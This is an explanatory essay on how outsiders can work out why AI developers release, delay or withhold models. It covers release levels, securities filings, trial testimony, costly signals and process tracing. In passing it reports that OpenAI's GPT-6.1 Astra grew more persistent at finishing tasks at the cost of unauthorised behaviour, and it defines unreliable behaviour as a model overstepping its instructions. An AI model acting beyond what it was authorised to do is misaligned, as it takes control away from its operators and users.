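# Explaining why AI developers release or withhold capabilities: methods, evidence and limits

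## What does it mean to explain a release decision?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train artificial intelligence models and then decide who may use them, when, and on what terms. Any such choice is a release decision, including the choice to let nobody outside the company use the model. Withholding means not making a model generally available or not making one of its capabilities available. A capability is something the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 set off a public argument, and outsiders have disagreed ever since about why laboratories withhold models or capabilities. Explaining a release decision means finding out what caused it, which is separate from judging whether it was right.

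In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic's shares had started trading on the Nasdaq eleven days earlier. Days before the listing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), a coalition of critics had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the morning of the essay the shares rose by roughly 7%.

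Amodei explained the delay by saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Even if this is entirely true, it leaves much unexplained. Anthropic set the standard itself, and could have set it lower or put more people on classifiers in the summer. A laboratory short of computing capacity, or eager to calm its critics after a stock listing, might have published the same sentence. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, updates to its top models, on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in Tech Trenches, a sceptical personal newsletter. So saying that the models are dangerous does not by itself explain why Anthropic released some and delayed others.

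It can also be unclear which decision needs explaining. Johnson's report treated the release pause and a six-week delay as one decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished them: Anthropic paused some releases, and separately moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The six-week delay concerns the training, as does Amodei's assurance that no safety incident lay behind the change. Evidence about one decision may not apply to the other. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay in training, which counts against the idea that the company came up with the delay after the listing, but the disclosure proves nothing either way about the release pause.

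### Degrees and forms of release

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 and arranges release options in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get the system in instalments while the developer studies possible harms | GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
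| Hosted | Send requests to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the model, under the developer's monitoring | GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Have the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM, GPT-J |

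*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) still uses the scheme as the starting point for its proposal. The levels don't quite form a single scale, because staging concerns time while the others concern the kind of access. Solaiman also treats "gating", the selection of who gets in, as a further choice that a developer can add to hosted, cloud or downloadable access. Nor does a system always stay at the level its developer chose. Stability AI began hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them twelve days after hosting began. The company's attitude to openness therefore doesn't explain why the weights became available early.

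A model can also be available but impractical to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) divides access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the model), technical usability and utility. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 at the prices used in the paper, excluding servers.

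Access to a hosted model can also change without the model moving on Solaiman's gradient. In July 2026 Anthropic planned to remove its model Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by credits (Android Authority, 2026). Eleven days later the company said it would keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the original plan to worries about computing capacity and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes mattered a good deal to subscribers on a fixed budget.

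Withholding takes several forms, and they need different explanations. A delay lasts until a set date or until a condition is met, such as better classifiers, so the explanation has to cover the timing. A restriction limits access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and the explanation has to cover why some users got access and others didn't. A developer may also release a model with a feature removed. It may train the model to refuse requests for working attacks on software, or let customers query the model but not train it further, as OpenAI did when it first offered GPT-3. A cancellation is final for that model. Silence is the hardest form to study. Solaiman notes that people outside a select group within the developer may not know a fully closed system exists, even after training is complete, so any list of withheld models includes only those that somebody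 has mentioned.

Observers sometimes disagree about whether a release has been delayed or cancelled. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, while the Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI meant to repair the model and ship it, the time needed for repairs would be enough to explain the decision. If it had dropped the model, we would also want to know why the repairs were not worth making, and cost or a better successor on the way would be serious candidates.

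### Rather than what?

A question about why a laboratory withheld a model is incomplete until we specify what else the laboratory might have done. This alternative is the contrast, and changing it can change the right answer, as Anthropic's pause of November 2026 illustrates.

Anthropic's business and standing policy explain why it paused rather than publish the weights for anyone to download. It sells access to its Claude models and keeps the weights to itself, as it did long before November. There is also a safety explanation. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats the familiar point that a developer can neither take back downloadable weights nor monitor what people do with them, but that reason isn't specific to November either.

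Amodei's statement helps explain why Anthropic paused rather than releasing the models with safeguards, since the classifiers are the safeguards and he says they were not good enough. One could then ask why Anthropic did not use something cruder, such as a block on all computer-security questions. The answer would probably involve customers, who have little use for a model that refuses ordinary security work.

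Weak classifiers explain why the release was paused, but not why the pause was open-ended rather than a month long. Its length depends on how fast the staff could improve the classifiers and on what the developer lost each month while rivals kept releasing products. People were considering that loss. In September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three sources who said that Anthropic was weighing a launch to counter OpenAI's momentum, shortly after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. One person may therefore name misuse as the cause of the pause, and another may name competitive pressure as the reason it did not last longer, without disagreeing.

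In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The order explains why foreign nationals lost access, but not why Americans did too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An explanation that cited only the order would miss that a working identity check might have kept the models available to millions of people.

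### Causes, reasons and effects

The usual reasons laboratories withhold models may not explain a particular decision, such as the November pause. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters (a rough measure of size) tended towards the open end of the gradient and that more powerful ones tended to be closed. Greater risk might explain this, but the powerful models came largely from big companies, which also had commercial motives, so the pattern fits at least two explanations. Even if researchers could settle which of them usually holds, a laboratory might still withhold one large model because it had run out of processors.

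The effects of a release decision are a separate subject from the reasons for it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) sets out a mathematical model of whether well-resourced or constrained actors gain most when a developer releases open weights, and one could answer that question completely without knowing why any laboratory had withheld anything. Effects are also weak evidence of reasons. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pause, but this doesn't show that Anthropic paused in order to raise them, because the rise came after the decision. The people who decided could have been motivated by expecting a rise, but that needs its own evidence. It is also doubtful how much of the rise was due to the pause. Tech Trenches, a critic of the company, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy.

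A cause is a factor that made a difference to the decision. Causes are usually described with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some factor had been different. For example, if the classifiers had met the standard in November, Anthropic would have released the models. Whether anybody can know such a thing is a hard question. A stated reason is what the developer says influenced its decision. A justification is a consideration that makes the decision a good one, whether or not it influenced anybody.

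A single sentence can combine claims about effects and causes with a justification. Amodei writes that at many points Anthropic has given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, to make a choice in line with its mission. This includes a claim about effects, that the company lost revenue, which accounts could in principle confirm. It also includes a claim about causes, that Anthropic accepted the loss for the sake of its mission, and a justification, that the choice did fit the mission. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but denies that it always does, and adds that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways that are not obvious. If circumstances did force the choice, it may have been just as good, but the causal claim would still be false.

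Developers often give no reason for their release decisions. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored ten major developers on their public disclosures and found that most did not explain how or why they made certain release decisions. Disclosure has since improved somewhat. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counted seven developers that disclose the stages of a release and seven that disclose risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which they would, for example, decline to release a model. A threshold published in advance is more useful to an investigator than a reason given afterwards, because the company could not have tailored it to the outcome, but the investigator still has to find out whether anyone consulted it.

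### The candidate causes

Disputes about release keep returning to the same handful of causes.

- Misuse risk is the danger that people will use a model to do harm, for instance to break into computers. This is Amodei's account of the November pause.
- Unreliable model behaviour is the danger that the model will overstep its instructions with no ill will on the user's part. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.
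- Cost and computing capacity matter because every user of a hosted model occupies the developer's processors. Willison's reading of the Fable 5 episode belongs here.
- Competition pulls both ways. A rival's launch is a motive to release, while the fear that rivals will copy a model, or train their own on its answers, is a motive to keep it in. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property next to misuse among the reasons for withholding training code and technical papers.
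- Law and government pressure run from a binding order, as in June 2026, to the mere prospect of legislation.
- Product quality covers the model that is too slow, too erratic or too little better than the last one to be worth selling. A company has little to gain from announcing this. It also shades into unreliable behaviour, since an agent that ignores its instructions is a hazard and a bad product at once.
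- Publicity is the critics' favourite. A withheld model sounds powerful and its maker sounds responsible. Tech Trenches claims to have heard this "song" from the laboratories since 2019.

Several of these factors may affect one decision, and one may act through another, as when fear of misuse leads a government to issue an order. Investor pressure, which Scripps News mentions in Anthropic's case, is not listed separately because it would have to act through revenue, the race with OpenAI, or the company's image, which are already on the list.

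### Who decides?

The convenient phrase "Anthropic decided" treats a large company as one person. The political scientist Graham Allison examined what this habit can hide in his study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and as the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971. He analyzed the same events using three models of how a government acts, and each led him to look for different facts.

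The unitary-actor model treats a government as a single agent that compares its options and picks the one that best serves its aims. Under this model, the Soviet Union placed missiles in Cuba as a calculated move, perhaps to correct an unfavourable nuclear balance. An investigator applying the model to an AI laboratory would look at the leadership's aims and at what it believed when it made the decision, including which options it had, how much revenue it would lose per month of delay, when rivals would launch and how much harm it feared. If the model is right, the decision should change when those estimates change.

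In the organisational-routine model, an apparent choice is the output of standing procedures. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba without camouflage, in plain view of American spy planes. This is much easier to explain as the habit of crews who had never camouflaged such sites at home than as the plan of a secretive government. At a laboratory, the relevant evidence would be launch checklists, test thresholds, the safety framework (a developer's published rules on which safeguards a given level of capability requires) and, above all, what the same procedures produced for earlier models. For the November pause, it would help a great deal to know when Anthropic set the standard that its classifiers failed. A standard set the previous spring would point to routine, while one drawn up in the autumn with these particular models in view would look more like a fresh choice.

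In the internal-bargaining model, a decision has no single chooser. It emerges from bargaining among people with different jobs, information and power, and may be something none of them wanted at the start. The American naval blockade of Cuba, for example, followed days of argument among President Kennedy's advisers, some of whom had pressed for an air strike. To explain an AI laboratory's decision this way, one would want to know who took part, what the heads of research, safety, sales and law each asked for, and who gave way. Evidence could come from internal messages, sworn testimony and resignations. Some traces of this bargaining reach the press. Beaumont reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that its own researchers had voiced. Nolan reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that build and run its models, to alignment, security and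 safeguards, with more than 100 to follow. The number of staff moved is consistent with either a strategy set by the company's leaders or a victory for the safety teams.

Researchers use several kinds of methods to try to decide between rival explanations, and each relies on a different comparison. Process tracing compares the steps people took in a single decision with the steps each explanation predicts. Probabilistic weighing compares how likely the same evidence would be under each explanation. Qualitative comparative analysis compares the combinations of conditions present in several decisions. Studies across countries and dates compare places or times that differ in one condition, such as a legal order, but are much alike in other ways. Counterfactual analysis compares the decision a laboratory made with a hypothetical one.

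## What records do release decisions leave, and how far can they be trusted?

All of these methods need records of what people in a laboratory knew, wanted and did. Most of the people who make those records have something at stake. A company wants customers and investors to trust it, its rivals would prefer they didn't, and former employees may own shares, hold a grudge or work for a competitor. They often still tell the truth, so pointing out an interest doesn't settle whether a claim is true.

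### How to judge a claim

We can assess a company's statement by asking how likely the company would have been to make it if the explanation it supports were false. If the company would have said the same thing whatever its reasons, the statement is weak evidence of what those reasons were.

In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. His statement supports the safety explanation only modestly, because a laboratory short of processors might have said the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also published the classifiers' error rates and the date it set the standard, because a company with no classifier problem would have had to make up figures that its own staff could contradict.

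Competitors' claims also need to be read with their interests in mind. In 2023 Elon Musk signed a public letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and later founded a rival, xAI. When his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had disclosed, when he signed, that he had started his own AI company (Delouya, Gold and Maruf 2026, *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*). The signature is poor evidence of his motive, because someone who thought the systems were dangerous and someone who wanted time to catch up would both have signed. OpenAI argued that Musk was suing to bring down a competitor, but a defendant would probably argue this whether or not it was true.

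Employees who leave can be more convincing, because they usually give something up by leaving. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and playing with people's lives. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts, but that some of it might be "PR and marketing" with both Anthropic and OpenAI close to a stock listing. Publicity for Anthropic seems an unlikely motive for somebody who has just quit, though an investigator would want to know what Coxon gave up and where he went next. But even if he was sincere, his post was about where the industry is heading, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic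 held back a particular model because of danger or because of cost. A former employee's account of who asked for a delay, and at which meeting, would be much more useful.

### Announcements and system cards

The most accessible records are those companies publish about themselves, such as launch announcements and system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). They are good evidence of what a company was willing to say on a given date, and are often the only source for its test results. They are weaker evidence of why the company made a release decision, because it can accurately describe what it did during a delay without explaining the delay.

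OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, cite this as a case of a company keeping a development internal. The safety work may have taken all six months, but OpenAI could also have used the time to finish the product and find computing capacity. To tell what determined the release date, we would need to know which of these jobs finished last. The model also wasn't wholly internal during that period. On launch day, Microsoft said that its new Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4, and that people who had used it in the previous five weeks had already tried an early version.

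Companies also revise what they publish. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy no longer included the promise. The main version history did not flag the removal, it said, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, and Obsolete replied that the original promise had been more specific. Either way, an investigator who read only the current policy in 2025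 would not have known that Anthropic had once made a different commitment. It is safest to use the version in force on the day of the decision.

### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions, so companies write prospectuses more carefully than blog posts. But the SEC does not vouch for their contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

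Anthropic says in its IPO filing that its Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for capabilities that could help cyberattackers, that it decides case by case, and that the results may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use (Sharma 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). It also says that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It warns that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense (quoted in The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

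Risk factors describe what might happen, and lawyers draft them broadly so that the company has warned investors of whatever goes wrong. These passages would be equally accurate if Anthropic later withheld a model for safety, cost or any other reason, so they provide almost no evidence about the cause of the November pause.

The commercial passages are more helpful because they let us estimate what a delay costs. Anthropic says new models drive customers' usage and hence its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to hold back a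 finished model for long out of indifference, but danger, limited capacity or weak performance could still explain a delay.

Readers disagree about how strongly the prospectus warns of AI's dangers. Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, and noted that few if any public companies have warned that their technology could cause human extinction. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. Both readings are plausible, since the lawyers want every hazard mentioned and the people selling the shares want investors to stay calm. Anthropic also states in the filing, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its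 goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Under the rule above, a standard disclaimer like this shouldn't count against Anthropic's sincerity, because a company wholly devoted to its purpose would have included it too.

Comparing successive drafts of a filing can reveal more than reading the final text. Anthropic first submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June 2026, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how to compare such versions line by line to see which disclosures may have drawn the SEC's attention. The same method could show when Anthropic changed what it told investors about withholding models, but not why. According to the article, companies also revise filings because their business has changed or because management prefers other wording.

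### Leaks and interviews

Wang and Soni had seen the prospectus about four weeks before Anthropic published it. A leaked draft like this can show what a company was prepared to say before the public reacted, and internal messages can show options it never mentioned publicly. The main problem is that someone chooses which documents to leak, often because they have lost an argument inside the company, and a reporter then chooses which lines to print. People also write internal messages to persuade colleagues, or with a future lawsuit in mind. And a company may have cut text from a leaked draft before publication because it was wrong, embarrassing or badly written.

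Interviews can provide details that documents leave out, including the order of events and who was worried. In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, were at a conference in Santa Clara when they learned that a trial suggested a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They spent hours on the results in a hotel room and still weren't sure that the model was safe. Anthropic held back the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for ten days. This account comes from a TIME investigation, as retold by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

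This account is better evidence than a general claim to care about safety because it specifies a model, a trigger and a length of time, and other people were present. But it also portrays the company favorably, and the staff who tell magazines such stories are usually those the company is happy to put forward. We don't hear about the tests that worried someone but didn't delay a release. One could check the account by looking for the planned launch date in messages sent before the trial results arrived. If Anthropic had already moved the date for another reason, the account could be wrong about the cause even if every other detail were accurate.

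### Testimony and inquiries

Witnesses under oath risk prosecution for lying, and the other side's lawyers can confront them with documents. Musk's suit against OpenAI produced some testimony about releases. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, said that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This doesn't show that the board thought ChatGPT dangerous, because a director could object to the lack of communication while thinking the product harmless. Zilis also works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

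Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave more specific evidence. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. When asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, which is a reason for caution. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when OpenAI's board of directors dismissed him in 2023, which a witness out to damage him would have been less likely to volunteer. If her account is right, an investigator shouldn't assume that a model passed a safety review just because OpenAI's procedures required one.

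A trial record also has gaps, because a court hears only what bears on the legal claims. Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a nonprofit, so nobody had to establish why OpenAI released or withheld any particular model. The judge also refused to let lawyers tell the jury that AI might kill everyone. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but we can't tell from the verdict whether the jurors believed Zilis or Murati.

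Outside investigators can sometimes see documents that reporters can't. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against the popular theory that the directors had seen something frightening in the laboratory. But OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see how the firm distinguished trust from safety. A false statement about a safety review, such as the one Murati alleges, would involve both.

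Governments may publish even less. A July 2026 notice from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?*, points to a TechCrunch article on the lack of transparency in how the US government evaluates and approves models for release, including OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable. If officials don't explain what they examined, their approval shows that the government allowed a release, but little about whether the government changed the company's plans.

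### Does it help if the decision was expensive?

Since statements are cheap, one might look instead for actions that cost the company something. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner took this approach in *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report of October 2023. They borrowed the idea of a costly signal from the study of international relations: a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to keep its word. They described four kinds of cost:

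- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be damaging to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered.
- Instalment costs are ones the sender commits itself to go on paying.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can win them back over time.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used the first version of Claude as their example of restraint by an AI company. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and did not sell it that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and *Anthropic IPO*, in Financial Express, dates Claude's first public launch to the first quarter of 2023. Imbrie and colleagues argued that Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue by holding Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classed this loss as an instalment cost and argued that it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

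Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report appeared, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had reproached her for it. An OpenAI director had little to gain by praising a rival, so her praise for Anthropic is more believable as her own opinion, though she could still have been wrong about Anthropic's reasons.

Anthropic's own account matches the report. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research before deploying it, and had begun deployment once the gap between Claude and what was publicly available had narrowed. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* adds that Anthropic gave selected safety researchers access from 2022, before Claude was on sale. If true, this shows that the model worked well enough to be studied, but not that Anthropic had a product ready to sell.

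The main objection is that an expensive act may still benefit the company. A reputation for restraint can attract researchers, cautious corporate customers and sympathetic regulators. Suppose a company expects withholding a model to cost it C in lost business and bring it B in reputation. A company that cares nothing about harm will withhold the model if B > C, while one that also puts a value V on avoiding harm will withhold it if B + V > C. The two behave differently only when C lies between B and B + V, so a costly act is evidence of concern only if the company expected to lose more than it would get back.

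It is hard to say whether this was so for Claude. C should be what Anthropic expected the delay to cost in the summer of 2022, when nobody had sold a chatbot on the scale that ChatGPT later reached. The delay looks enormously expensive in hindsight because ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. B is equally uncertain. In its later prospectus, Anthropic says the market will reward reliable and secure AI, which suggests that it expects some return, but it also describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear. I think the episode is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was unusually willing to wait, but weaker evidence that it expected to lose by waiting.

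### OpenAI's text watermark

We can compare public and private reasons directly only when records of both exist. One such case is the text watermark that OpenAI developed for ChatGPT. Such a watermark slightly alters how the model chooses words, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find but readers don't notice. Teachers could use the detector to catch students who hand in ChatGPT's work.

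In August 2024, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum of the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had spent about two years debating a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text, and that the tool had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents they had seen, it was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. In a 2023 OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. People familiar with a June 2024 meeting of senior staff told the Journal that those present agreed the tool worked well, but that the survey results remained a major concern.

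OpenAI responded by updating a post on its website, which gave other reasons and did not mention losing customers. OpenAI said the watermark held up against small changes such as paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by having another model reword the text or by running it through a translation system. OpenAI was also worried that a detector might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT.

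These reasons are compatible, since a tool can work well on ordinary homework and fail against determined cheats. OpenAI would probably have given its public reasons even if the survey had decided the matter, so those reasons don't rule out commercial worry. It is harder to explain why staff would still be discussing a year-old survey if the risk of losing users had played no part, which supports counting commercial worry among the causes. But OpenAI might have withheld the watermark even if the survey had gone the other way, and the Journal's sources may have been people who wanted it released.

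OpenAI did not launch the text watermark in the following year. In October 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for its own, SynthID-Text, which Google was already using in its Gemini chatbot. The survey had asked users about a watermark that a rival lacked, and now a major rival had one, so this is a small test of the survey explanation. OpenAI still didn't release its watermark, which counts slightly against the survey as the whole explanation, though students could also switch to chatbots with no watermark. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable form, so if OpenAI does release a text watermark, the law will be an obvious possible cause.

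### Sincere people can be wrong about their reasons

Even people who don't hide their reasons may not know them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured those further to the right. From left to right, the shares choosing each pair were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring a plausible reason, much as an observer would.

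Executives may know more about their reasons than the shoppers who chose stockings in a few seconds, because a release decision may take weeks of meetings and leave a trail of memos. But laboratory staff have a very plausible reason available before they decide. Somebody who works at a company founded to make AI safe, and who votes to delay a model that is both risky and unprofitable, may sincerely remember the risk as the reason and overlook the money.

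People's memories of what they expected can also change once they learn what happened. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong. Later they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given and to say which outcomes had occurred. Most overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The effect appeared in about two-thirds of the students after a couple of weeks and in more than four-fifths after three to six months.

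An engineer interviewed a year after a delay may remember having always expected the model to fail its safety test, even if they didn't. A forecast, message or set of minutes written before the result is better evidence of what the engineer expected. Such records can also be slanted, but they can't have been adjusted to fit an outcome that was still unknown.

### Decisions that nobody announces

These records cover only decisions that somebody mentioned, and the unmentioned ones are probably different. A company may gain from saying that it withheld a model because it was dangerous, but has good reason to keep quiet if it did so to stop rivals from copying the model. Suppose companies withheld five models because of danger and five because of competition, and announced all of the first five but only one of the others. An outsider would see six cases and conclude that danger explained five-sixths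 of decisions to withhold, when it actually explained half.

Field and colleagues give some idea of what might be missing. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 AI researchers, including seven who worked at leading AI companies and four who used to. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on the narrower question of models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on things like which company it was or whether the government intervened.

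In 12 interviews, people cited preserving a competitive advantage as a reason to hold models back. Limited computing capacity came up in 10, since a company might earn more by using its processors for its own research than by serving customers. Security, including the fear that others would misuse or copy the technology, came up in only six. The financial pressure to sell, which favors release, came up in 10. One startup founder thought people overestimated the chance that laboratories would keep models secret, because holding a model back is expensive and the laboratories have to keep raising money.

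These are predictions, so they don't show how many models companies have actually withheld. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, but only 25 took part, ten of them recruited through personal networks and recommendations. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude, which is made by one of the companies under discussion, to sort the participants' positions on internal and public release. Still, 11 of the participants had worked inside these companies, and they and the other participants generally expected companies to withhold models mainly for reasons that companies seldom announce.

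Some releases may hide a decision to withhold another model. One PhD student in the study expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell. Outsiders would record the launch without knowing that the company had withheld the larger model. Other cases become public later. In March 2023, Anthropic told the public that it had held back the first version of Claude. By then, ChatGPT was already a success, and Anthropic was launching Claude to compete with it.

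## How is a decision reconstructed step by step?

Political scientists have used process tracing, the step-by-step study of a single case, to investigate questions such as why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in crises after the Second World War. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence. Evidence is diagnostic if it helps us tell one explanation from another, so an investigator needs at least two explanations to compare.

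### The procedure

Suppose a company planned to launch a model in March but launched it in May. The company says the model had broken into practice networks during testing. A former employee says the company didn't have enough processors to serve its customers.

The investigator first states both explanations as answers to the same question, in this case why the launch happened in May rather than March. The investigator then lists the steps each explanation implies and the traces each step should have left.

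| Step | Traces if the danger caused the delay | Traces if a shortage of processors caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Test logs that show the break-ins | A forecast of demand above capacity |
| Internal report | A memo from the testers to the head of safety | A memo from the infrastructure team to the finance department |
| Recommendation | A request to wait for better safeguards | A request to wait for a delivery of processors |
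| Decision | Minutes that make the launch conditional on safeguards | Minutes that make the launch conditional on the delivery |
| Announcement | Break-ins mentioned from the first draft | Early drafts with another reason, or none |

Then the investigator looks for all of these traces, including any that would support the less appealing explanation. Collier suggests starting with a timeline, because we can't explain how a situation changed until we have described it accurately at each moment. The timeline might show that the company postponed the launch on 1 March and that the testers first saw a break-in on 12 March. The danger then can't explain the original postponement, though it may explain why the delay lasted until May. The investigator would revise the explanation to say that the company postponed the launch for lack of processors and extended the delay because of the break-ins. This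 new explanation implies other traces, such as a second decision in mid-March, and the investigator looks for those next.

In *Process-Tracing Methods* (2013), Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen distinguish testing an explanation from building one. An investigator tests an explanation by working out what evidence it implies and looking for that evidence, and builds one by starting with the evidence and working back to something that could have produced it. Beach and Pedersen add that explaining a particular outcome usually requires going back and forth between the two.

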